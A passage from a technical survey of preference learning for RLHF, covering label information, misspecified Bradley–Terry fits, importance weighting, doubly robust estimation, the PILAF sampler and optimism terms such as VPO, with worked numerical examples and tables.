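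Coverage also depends on the prompts. Das and colleagues consider N prompts, each with two responses described by two features. Let z be the better response's features minus the worse response's. On all but one prompt, z = (1, 0), and on the remaining prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point in the direction (1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by the same amount on every prompt.

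With 1,000 prompts, that lead is 6.9 in their construction. If developers pick 50 prompts at random, there is about a 90% chance that they miss the exceptional prompt and that every label favours the better response. The fit, with θ limited to its true length, then puts all its weight on the first feature and picks the wrong response on the exceptional prompt, a shortfall of 6.9. Das and colleagues measure performance on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the shortfall is only 0.007. The example is a stronger argument for exploration if rare prompts are important than if only average performance counts.

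### The information in each label

The coverage term treats all labels alike, although the curvature that a label adds also depends on p(1 − p). Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, a paper on sampling pairs for labelling, give the information matrix for any sampling distribution μ over prompts and pairs. With equal weights it is

I(μ) = E[p(1 − p) · g gᵀ], where g = ∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, y′).

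The expectation is over prompts and pairs drawn from μ, and p and g are evaluated at the true rewards. I(μ) is the average curvature that one label adds to the loss. The second term in a neural reward model's Hessian averages to zero because c − p has mean zero at the true rewards. If the pairs are independent and the model is correct, the covariance of the fitted parameters is approximately I(μ)⁻¹/n for large n.

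The factor p(1 − p), which is the variance of the label, is largest when the responses are evenly matched, while g gᵀ is large when they affect the parameters in very different ways. Feng and colleagues observe that a good sampling scheme has to balance the two, since responses that differ a lot often have different rewards as well.

With a single feature, we can calculate the most informative gap. The gap is Δ = θz, so the information about θ is p(1 − p)z², which is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p). An evenly matched pair is not always the most informative, because comparing two responses with the same feature value gives no information about θ. The information is therefore zero at a gap of 0, peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where labellers choose the better response 92% of the time, and then falls towards zero.

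If each response has its own reward, g is the same size for every pair, and only the label variance matters. The standard error of one reward gap after n labels is 1/√(n p(1 − p)), so a standard error of 0.5 requires n = 4/(p(1 − p)).

| True gap | Probability that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Expected wins for the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
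| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 226 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 1,620 | 4.0 |

The last column shows the reason for the growth. Measuring a large gap requires seeing the worse response win about four times, and these upsets become exponentially rarer as the gap grows. The counts are approximate, especially for the larger gaps. When four upsets are expected, there is about a 2% chance of seeing none, which would make the fitted gap infinite.

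A well-placed third response can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose A leads B by 6, and M lies halfway between them. Estimating the A–M and M–B gaps separately and adding them takes about 350 labels in total, compared with 1,620 for comparing A and B directly with the same standard error.

### From preference error to reward error

The same calculation shows why theoretical guarantees for reward learning often contain a factor that is exponential in the range of rewards. Labels directly reveal choice probabilities, and one has to convert these into rewards. For a small error, the change in probability is the change in the gap times the slope of the logistic function, which is p(1 − p). Dividing by the slope gives

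reward error ≈ preference error / (p(1 − p)) = preference error × (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)).

An error of 0.001 in the choice probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 when the two responses have equal rewards, but about 0.4 when their rewards differ by 6. If rewards can differ by as much as R, the worst-case ratio of reward error to probability error is roughly e^R. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this conversion from probability error to reward error as the source of the exponential dependence in earlier analyses.

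The factor describes the worst case, and how much it matters depends on what one needs to know. If A leads B by 6, a few labels will usually show which is better. A small gap is harder to estimate when it has to be inferred from large ones. Suppose that A and B have rewards of 6 and 5, and labellers compare each of them only with a third response, C, whose reward is 0. A beats C 99.8% of the time and B beats C 99.3% of the time. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 2,200 labels on each of the two pairs, whereas comparing A with B directly takes about 20 labels. The same problem arises when a policy has improved far beyond its reference policy and the second response in each pair always comes from the reference policy.

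Lopsided choices have less random variation, so their probabilities are easier to estimate, and multiplying the worst-case errors therefore overstates the reward error. The error in a win rate observed over n comparisons is about √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p(1 − p) gives a reward error of 1/√(n p(1 − p)). If κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), the error grows with √κ rather than κ, which at a reward gap of 6 means a factor of 20 instead of 405. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains 1/γ, which is κ, while Das and colleagues obtain √κ for the shortfall of their final policy.

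Das and colleagues believe that √κ is unavoidable when the guarantee concerns rewards rather than choice probabilities. The table of label counts suggests this is plausible if only lopsided comparisons are available. But an algorithm could still avoid such comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues present an algorithm for which the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with the reward range, partly because it keeps updating the second sampler.

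The guarantees can be extremely weak for procedures that do not take such steps. The monograph by Chen and colleagues gives a regret bound for VPO with the factor exp(2r_max + r_max/β), where r_max limits the length of θ. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is e¹², or about 163,000. An upper bound this large gives little indication of how VPO will perform in practice.

### When no reward function fits the labels

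So far we have assumed that some reward function in the model class produces the true choice probabilities. If none does, the model is misspecified, and the fit has to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. Pairs that appear more often then have more influence on the result.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove that the fitted reward function depends on which responses are compared, assuming unlimited labels and that both responses come from the same policy π. They first show that the best-fitting reward function gives the correct average probability that each response beats another sampled from π. This is the population version of the rule that observed and expected wins must match. It constrains only averages, so the fit can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel.

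They prove that if the best fit is wrong about any pair, some other policy that produces the same set of responses leads to a different reward function. Suppose the fit is wrong about y against y′, and let π′ be the policy that halves the probability of every response except y′ and moves the other half to y′. The comparison with y′ now counts for more in y's average. The old fit gets that comparison wrong, so its errors no longer cancel, and it cannot be the best fit under π′.

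The choice of pairs can have a large effect on the fit when preferences form a cycle. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, but no set of rewards can reproduce all three, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The fitted rewards therefore depend on how the labels are divided among the pairs.

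| Share of labels on A–B, B–C and C–A | Fitted rewards of A, B and C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.85, 0, −0.85 | A, B, C |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.44, 0, −0.44 | A, B, C |
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | Tie |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | −0.85, 0.85, 0 | B, C, A |

In the first row, the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. This error can't be detected from the labels, because none of them compare A with C and the model fits both observed win rates perfectly. Moving a tenth of the labels to the A–C pair cuts the fitted gaps by almost half.

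In a sampling loop, policy updates change these shares. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. Most of the informative pairs then include A, which usually beats B and usually loses to C. A reward model fitted to these pairs alone gives C a reward of 0.58, A 0 and B −0.58, so the next update favours C. Once C dominates the samples, B gets the highest reward, and once B dominates, A does. Fitting to all the accumulated labels slows this rotation. Munos and colleagues argue that because of such shifts, a reward model must be completely relearned after each round of data collection.

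Aggregate preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people, who rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model can also be misspecified when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.8. Under the model, the first two probabilities imply that A beats C 94% of the time. The fitted reward gap between A and C is 2.77 if labellers never compare them directly and 1.94 if they compare all three pairs equally often. If they never compare A with B, the gap falls to 1.39 and A and B receive equal rewards. A reward model that is too simple also makes the fit depend on which responses are compared. Leiner and colleagues illustrate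 this by fitting a straight line to a curve, where the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and directly predicts which one will be chosen. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions for pairs in the training data do not depend on how often each pair appeared, but with limited data they can.

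If one keeps the reward model, the best fit is undefined until one specifies the pairs on which to judge it. Leiner and colleagues fix an evaluation policy in advance and judge the fit on the pairs that policy would choose. This determines the weights, because each observation must count in proportion to its probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it.

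## Reweighting the loss for the way pairs were sampled

The labelled pairs may be distributed differently from the pairs developers want the reward model to get right, called the target distribution. The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives a labelled pair more weight if the sampler produced it less often than the target distribution would have.

### The importance-weighted loss

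Let μ be the distribution that the labelled pairs came from and ν the distribution that matters. Each pair gets the weight w = ν(x, y, y′)/μ(x, y, y′). If ℓ is the pair's term in the preference loss, averaged over the labeller's possible answers, the weighted loss has the average

Σ μ · (ν/μ) · ℓ = Σ ν · ℓ,

where both sums run over all prompts and pairs. The right-hand side is the loss on pairs drawn from ν. The label does not enter the weight, because a labeller who sees a given pair answers in the same way whichever distribution it came from.

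The correction is useful when a policy has moved away from the model that supplied its training pairs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model on the original labels, weighted to match the current policy. If both responses came independently from π_ref, the weight is

w = π(y|x) π(y′|x) / (π_ref(y|x) π_ref(y′|x)).

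If the reward model is misspecified, the weights change the rewards that the fit converges to as labels accumulate; otherwise they have no effect on that limit. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With 45% of the labels on A–B, 45% on B–C and 10% on C–A, the unweighted fit ranks A first with a reward of 0.44. To count the three pairs equally, each label on the first two pairs gets a weight of 0.74 and each label on C–A a weight of 3.33. With enough labels, the weighted fit gives A, B and C equal rewards.

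Weights cannot make up for pairs that never appear. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every response some probability, so in principle any pair can appear. Some pairs become impossible if the sampler truncates its choices, as Asghari and colleagues do when they draw each token from the five most likely. Exploratory rules create a further difficulty when a procedure generates many candidates and sends the labeller the most uncertain pair. The probability of choosing that pair then depends on every other set of candidates the procedure might have generated, and there is usually no formula for it.

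### What the weights cost

A few heavily weighted labels can dominate the fit. The usual measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. In the cycle example, 100 labels have an effective sample size of 62. If the reward model is correct, reweighting reduces precision without any benefit, because unweighted maximum likelihood already has the smallest variance achievable with many labels.

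The problem is much worse for language models, because the weight of a response is a product over its tokens. If the current policy gives each token a probability 1.05 times as high as the sampler did, a 200-token response has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If this is true of both responses in a pair, the pair's weight is about 300 million. At a ratio of 0.95 per token, a single response has a weight of about 0.000035. As a rough illustration, suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 10,000 labelled pairs of 200-token responses have an effective sample size of about 180.

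Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that shows the same drawback. If no weight exceeds W, their bound on the excess loss is W times the bound for unweighted fitting. It still goes to zero as labels accumulate, but with W in the thousands it is too loose to be useful for any realistic dataset. The problem is milder in recommender systems. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) divides each observation's loss by the probability that the system showed the item to the user, and warns that small probabilities let a few observations dominate.

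### Normalising, clipping and flattening

Normalising the weights means dividing the weighted sum by the total weight instead of the number of observations. This steadies an estimated average, but it only rescales a loss over a fixed dataset, so it does not change which reward function minimises that loss. The rescaling matters if the loss also contains a penalty, or if training normalises within small batches. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which reweights test cases for language models' written reasoning, normalises its weights but does not cap them. Leaving them uncapped is reasonable there because the largest weight is 3.83 and the mean is 1.95.

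Clipping replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. This limits the variance but biases the loss towards the sampler's distribution. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's DPO loss by a clipped ratio for the current policy. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B. For summarising Reddit posts, the best cap they tried was about 2.7, far below the raw weights that long responses can have. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

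This gain probably does not come from a better estimate of the target loss. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell as training went on. The ratio must average 1 over all the responses the sampler could produce, so a falling average suggests that the dataset contains few of the responses the policy now favours. The labelled pairs gradually stop contributing to the loss, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

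If the weights depend on the policy being trained, the optimiser could also lower the loss by shrinking the weights of pairs the policy predicts badly. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), proposed by Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues in 2024, therefore treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains. WPO weights each pair by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues object that this corrects the mismatch only if the sampler gave every response the same probability. In their tests, WPO beat DPO in three of four summarisation settings and lost to it in both chatbot settings.

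To limit their weights, Ackermann and colleagues first divide by a mixture of 90% sampler and 10% current policy instead of the sampler's probability alone, which keeps every weight below 10. They then raise the weights to the power 0.001, which removes almost all of the correction. No weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair's weight falls to 0.5 only if its original ratio is around 10⁻³⁰¹.

Their full procedure still did well. It alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy, and it moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time. In summarisation with the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a larger reward model acting as judge preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But a breakdown from a single run suggests that the weights contributed little:

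| Training procedure | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| New KL reference point, original reward model | 67.5% |
| New reference point and one weighted refit | 68.6% |
| New reference point and two weighted refits | 71.7% |

Importance weighting looks more convincing in the toy problem, where each response is a point in a plane and the weights are not flattened. With importance weighting, the policy came close to the best achievable reward in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

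One can also multiply fewer ratios together. *SIPO* (2025) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It computes and clips a weight for each step.

### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate uses importance weights only to correct the errors of a prediction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use one to estimate how often responses from a policy π would beat responses from π_ref. They start with a preference model, ĝ(y, y′), which predicts the probability that y beats y′. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let c be 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. Each labelled pair then contributes

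½ E[ĝ(z, y) + ĝ(z, y′)] + ½ [w(y) − w(y′)] · [c − ĝ(y, y′)],

where the expectation is over a new response z drawn from π. The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second is a correction based on how far the actual label differs from the prediction.

Suppose there are two responses, A and B. π_ref produces each half the time, π always produces A, and A truly beats B 80% of the time. If a tie between identical responses counts as one half, the true win rate of π is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the preference model wrongly predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, the prediction alone gives a win rate of 0.55. Half of the labelled pairs contain both responses, and the correction averages 0.2 in these pairs, so it adds 0.1 overall and brings the estimate to 0.65. If the preference model is right but the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and leaves the prediction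 unchanged on average. The estimate therefore converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the weights are correct.

The weights are also less extreme than before. The opponent comes from π_ref in both the data and the target, so each ratio covers one response instead of two. With 200 tokens per response and a ratio of 1.05 per token, the weight is 17,000 instead of 300 million, and Xu and colleagues still clip it. Their method then trains the policy to maximise its estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. It does not need a reward function, so it can work even when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model.

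### T-PILAF: weighting through the choice of sampler

Developers who control the sampler can make important pairs appear more often in the first place. Feng and colleagues do this in T-PILAF, the theoretical version of their sampling method, Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback. They want the gradient of the preference loss to point in the direction that most improves J, the KL-regularised objective evaluated with the true rewards.

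In DPO, r is the policy's implicit reward. Let Δ be the fitted gap, Δ* the true gap and g = ∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, y′). Averaged over the labeller's possible answers, a gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in proportion to

[σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ)] · g.

To find the gradient of J, note that r already contains the KL penalty, so J is the average of r* − r over responses from π, where r* is the true reward. Its gradient is the covariance of r* − r with ∇r, divided by β. A covariance equals half the average product of the differences between two independent draws, so

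∇J = (1/(2β)) · E[(Δ* − Δ) · g],

with both responses drawn from π. The gradient of J thus depends on the error in the reward gap, while the gradient of the loss depends on the error in the probability. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so there a substantial error in the gap barely changes the probability, and the loss mostly ignores it.

T-PILAF compensates by sampling large gaps more often. It defines an optimistic and a pessimistic variant of the policy:

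π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z⁺(x)

π⁻(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)) / Z⁻(x)

The normalisers Z⁺ and Z⁻ make the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), the sampler draws one response from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. Otherwise it draws both from π. The probability of drawing y first and y′ second is then

π(y|x) π(y′|x) · (1 + e^Δ) / (1 + Z⁺Z⁻).

The order of the responses does not affect the loss, so we can average this with the probability of the reverse order, which has e^(−Δ) in place of e^Δ. This replaces 1 + e^Δ with ½(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)). The expression in brackets is 1/σ′(Δ), where σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) is the slope of the logistic curve. Compared with drawing both responses from π, the sampler therefore weights each pair by

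1/(2σ′(Δ)),

apart from the factor 1 + Z⁺Z⁻, which varies between prompts. T-PILAF cancels that factor by giving each prompt a weight proportional to 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ in the loss.

Multiplying a pair's contribution to the loss gradient by this weight gives [σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ)]/(2σ′(Δ)), which is close to (Δ* − Δ)/2 when the fitted gap is nearly right. The loss gradient is then proportional to −∇J, up to a second-order error, so minimising the loss raises J. The table shows the weight's effect when the true gap exceeds the fitted gap by 0.5, which makes the ideal contribution 0.25.

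| Fitted gap | Error in probability | Pair weight, 1/(2σ′) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 11.1 | 0.20 |

Without the weights, an error at a gap of 0 counts almost seven times as much as the same error at a gap of 3. The weights make the two contributions nearly equal.

The approximation is inaccurate when the model is confidently wrong. With a fitted gap of 3 and a true gap of −1, the product is −7.6 when it should be −2. Feng and colleagues' bound on the second-order error accounts for this with the factor 1 + e^(2R), where R is the maximum size of a reward, so the bound is useful only when rewards are modest or the fit is already good.

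The same weights also make the labels more informative. Near the true rewards, T-PILAF samples lopsided pairs more often, by exactly the factor that offsets their small label variance. The fitted parameters are therefore most precise in the directions where errors would reduce J the most. Feng and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in J shrinks in proportion to d/n, for d parameters and n labels. They call the scheme optimal, but these theorems do not rule out a better sampler.

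### What the practical version drops

Calculating Z⁺ and Z⁻ would mean summing over every possible response, so the practical version, PILAF, replaces both with 1. The sampler then uses π⁺ and π⁻ for half of the pairs and π alone for the other half, and the prompt weights can be dropped because they are all equal.

Feng and colleagues justify this shortcut by saying that exp(r) stays close to 1 when β is small, but it did not in their own experiments. With β = 0.1 and a KL divergence of about 25, the implicit reward averages 2.5, so Z⁺ is typically at least e^2.5, or about 12. But only the product Z⁺Z⁻ matters, and any reward shared by all the responses to a prompt cancels out of it. The shortcut is therefore accurate if those responses have similar implicit rewards, but then π⁺ and π⁻ also differ little from π.

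PILAF also has to generate text one token at a time. Let h and h_ref be the logits of π and π_ref, the scores that a softmax function turns into token probabilities. PILAF samples each token from

π⁺: softmax((1 + β)h − βh_ref)

π⁻: softmax((1 − β)h + βh_ref).

The pessimistic variant moves part of the way back towards the reference policy, and the optimistic variant moves further away from it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and π gives the first a probability of 0.60 while π_ref gives it 0.30. With β = 0.1, its probability is 0.63 under π⁺ and 0.57 under π⁻. These small shifts accumulate over a long response. The rule only approximates the original definition, which reweights complete responses, because it can't account for what might follow each token.

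Each response from π⁺ or π⁻ requires running both the policy and the reference model. Generating a pair therefore takes 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling on average, while the labelling cost is the same.

### Experiments with PILAF

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, stood in for the labellers. They compared PILAF with three alternatives:

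- Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the current policy.
- Best-of-8 generates eight responses and labels the pair with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.
- The hybrid method is XPO, the exploratory variant of DPO by Xie and colleagues, which takes one response from the policy and one from π_ref and also changes the loss.

In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses to all the prompts and the simulated labeller judges them before training begins. Every method started from the same policy, produced by a first round of vanilla sampling, so the results are from the second round. In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs for every training step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better.

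| Setting and method | Reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative, best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Iterative, hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| Iterative, PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online, vanilla | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online, best-of-8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Online, hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| Online, PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

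(Feng and colleagues print −8.96 for the online hybrid method, but their own reward and KL figures give −8.07.)

PILAF has the best objective in both settings. In the online setting, its reward is barely higher than vanilla sampling's, and the improvement comes mostly from staying closer to the reference policy. Its advantage is larger when online training starts from a policy that has overfitted a fixed dataset, with a final objective of −6.19, compared with −7.28 for best-of-8 and −7.93 for vanilla sampling.

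In iterative DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and Feng and colleagues conclude that it also needs about 40% less labelling. This follows if training uses each label once. But their settings list two epochs of DPO training, and if those are two passes over the same labels, PILAF had already used every label before it reached those rewards. The 40% figure also leaves out the extra computation needed to generate the pairs.

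The tests are also favourable to the theory because the simulated labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, and because the same reward model provides the labels and measures the final reward. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is noise. The results are good evidence that the sampler helps when its assumptions hold, but they do not test it on people whose preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model.

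### Softening labels on rare comparisons

Importance weighting can give a rarely sampled pair a lot of influence. Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in January 2024, reduces that influence by gradually moving each label towards the model's prediction during training. In their example, one pair has 1,000 labels and another has one. Weighting the two pairs equally would multiply the single label's weight by 500 and reduce the effective sample size to four, but the fitted reward gap for that label's pair would still be infinite. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of labels above 500, there is a three-option problem where maximum likelihood has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large excess loss.

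Smoothing relies on how slowly a single label moves the rewards. If a pair has many labels, its rewards quickly reach roughly the right gap, before the labels have changed much. If a pair has only one label, the gap is still near zero when the label has softened to about one half, so there is little left to fit.

### Weights that remove a reward model's biases

Reweighting can also change what a reward model learns from its labels. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculate a weight for each training pair to reduce a reward model's preference for long and elaborately formatted responses. They measure this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones.

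Wang and colleagues start from a trained reward model and sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the data well. If the versions with a low loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those comparisons. The covariance between the two losses measures this effect, and its negative is called the pair's susceptibility. They choose a target, such as a lower loss on Hard and a higher loss on Easy, and solve for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve it. They then retrain the model on the reweighted loss, divided by the total weight.

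These weights depend on which response the labeller chose, so by design they move the fit away from the labellers' choice probabilities. About 5% of the weights are negative, and Wang and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. This makes sense only if one regards the labellers' preference for longer responses as a mistake.

With a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and about 74,500 training pairs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy ones, so overall accuracy was almost unchanged. The method uses RM-Bench to calculate the weights, which partly explains its measured success. On RewardBench 2, which Wang and colleagues used only to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

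The worst side effect was on safe requests that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy comparisons dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Setting separate targets for each subject area gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on the Hard comparisons and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

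## Adding an optimism term to the loss

An optimism term leads a policy to try responses that nobody has compared, which reweighting the labelled pairs does not do. The term changes the preference loss so that, among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, training favours one under which some policy would score highly. That policy then generates the next pairs, and people's choices confirm or correct the high score.

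### How long passive sampling can take

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. Let β be 0.05, and let π_ref produce B with probability e^(−10), or about once in 22,000 draws. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by e^(1/β) = e^20, so it produces B almost every time. Its KL-regularised value is about 0.5, and π_ref's is about zero.

Online DPO samples passively and refits after each label. Starting from π_ref, it nearly always draws A twice, and comparing A with itself adds only the constant log 2 to the loss. Only about one pair in 11,000 contains B. If β is 0.025 and π_ref produces B with probability e^(−20), the optimal policy still nearly always produces B, but only one pair in 243 million contains it.

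Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem on which every policy online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds can be at least 1/8 short of the best value. The probability of this does not shrink as β falls. The number of rounds is about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005. The same result holds for offline DPO and for versions that label a large batch between refits.

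### Errors that persist

P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed the remedy in adaptive control in 1982. A controller may repeatedly fit a model by maximum likelihood and take the action that looks best under it. If the model overrates an action, the controller takes it and the results correct the error. But the controller avoids actions that the model underrates, so those errors can last forever. The persistent errors therefore make the best achievable value look too low, never too high.

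Kumar and Becker compensated by biasing the likelihood towards models with a high optimal value. The bias has to be strong enough to separate models that fit the data equally well, but weak enough that accumulating data outweighs it. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this reward-biased likelihood to preference labels.

### From a reward loss to a policy loss

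Write J(r, π) for the KL-regularised objective of policy π under fitted rewards r, and J*(r) for its maximum over policies. For each prompt that maximum is β log Z(x), so J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. The starting point for VPO is to minimise

L(r) − αJ*(r),

where a larger α means more optimism. As it stands, this expression has no minimum. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the preference loss unchanged and raises J*(r) by 5, so the total falls by 5α, and one can repeat the step forever.

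Cen and colleagues therefore choose a calibration policy, π_cal, and allow only reward functions whose average over responses from π_cal is zero. In their monograph, Chen and colleagues instead subtract that average from J*(r), which has the same effect without a constraint. Either way, the optimism term measures how much better the best policy is than π_cal.

Calibration also makes J*(r) easy to compute. If π_r is the optimal policy for r, then for every response

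β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The left side does not depend on y, so we can average the right side over responses from any policy we like. Averaging over π_cal makes the first term zero, which leaves

J*(r) = −β · E[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_cal.

Replacing r with the implicit reward and dropping the part that contains only π_ref gives the VPO loss:

L_DPO(π) + αβ · E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

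Training reduces the second term by lowering the probability of responses that π_cal tends to produce. Up to a constant, this term equals −αβ times the KL divergence of π from π_cal, so optimism pushes the policy away from the calibration policy.

### Reversing the sign when no more labels will come

Overrating a response is a safe mistake only if someone will later compare it. With a fixed dataset nobody will, and the policy simply exploits the error. For offline training, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign and minimise L(r) + αJ*(r), which favours reward functions under which even the best policy scores modestly. They show that the resulting policy also maximises, over π, the quantity

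min_r [J(r, π) + L(r)/α].

The policy is the one that does best when an adversary picks the rewards but is penalized for contradicting the labels. This is a standard form of pessimism, and it needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty.

In the policy loss, the reversed term raises the probability of responses from π_cal. If π_cal is π_ref, the term adds a further penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If π_cal produces the responses that labellers preferred, the term resembles an existing fix for DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones.

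### Two responses, calibrated on A

Return to two responses and put the calibration policy entirely on A. A's reward is then zero, and B's reward equals the gap Δ between them. The optimal value is

J*(r) = β log(π_ref(A) + π_ref(B) · e^(Δ/β)),

and its derivative with respect to Δ is π(B), the probability of B under the optimal policy for that gap. If B wins k of n comparisons, the derivative of the preference loss is nσ(Δ) − k. Setting the derivative of the whole VPO loss to zero gives

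σ(Δ) = (k + απ(B))/n.

Optimism thus has the same effect as adding απ(B) to B's win count while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The logistic curve has slope 1/4 near a gap of zero, so the fitted gap there rises by about 4απ(B)/n. Pessimism subtracts the same amount from B's win count.

The table shows a case where A and B each win half of their comparisons, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and π_ref(B) = 0.2. Without an optimism term, the fitted gap would be zero and B's probability would be 0.20 in every row.

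| Labels | Gap with optimism | Probability of B | Gap with pessimism | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Infinite | 1 | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.20 | −0.008 | 0.20 |

The optimistic gap stays infinite until B has lost more than α comparisons, because at large gaps each comparison B loses adds about Δ to the preference loss, while the optimism term subtracts about αΔ. An untried response therefore gets sampled, while the gap soon shrinks for a response that keeps losing.

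With a fixed α, the boost fades faster than the uncertainty. After 100 labels, the boost is 0.008, but the standard error of the gap is still 0.2. In Cen and colleagues' theory, α grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so the boost shrinks at the same rate as the standard error.

The optimistic version was tested on simulated problems, including one with ten responses that had random rewards between 0 and 1. With a well-chosen α, its regret averaged over 50 runs was slightly higher than that of plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds, but lower in the long run.

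### SELM and XPO

Two other groups published nearly the same idea within days of VPO, in May 2024. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced SELM, and Xie and colleagues introduced XPO. The three losses differ mainly in the calibration policy.

| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Calibration policy |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | αβ · E[log π(y\|x)], y from π_cal | Any fixed policy |
| SELM | αβ · E[log π(y\|x)], y from π_ref | π_ref |
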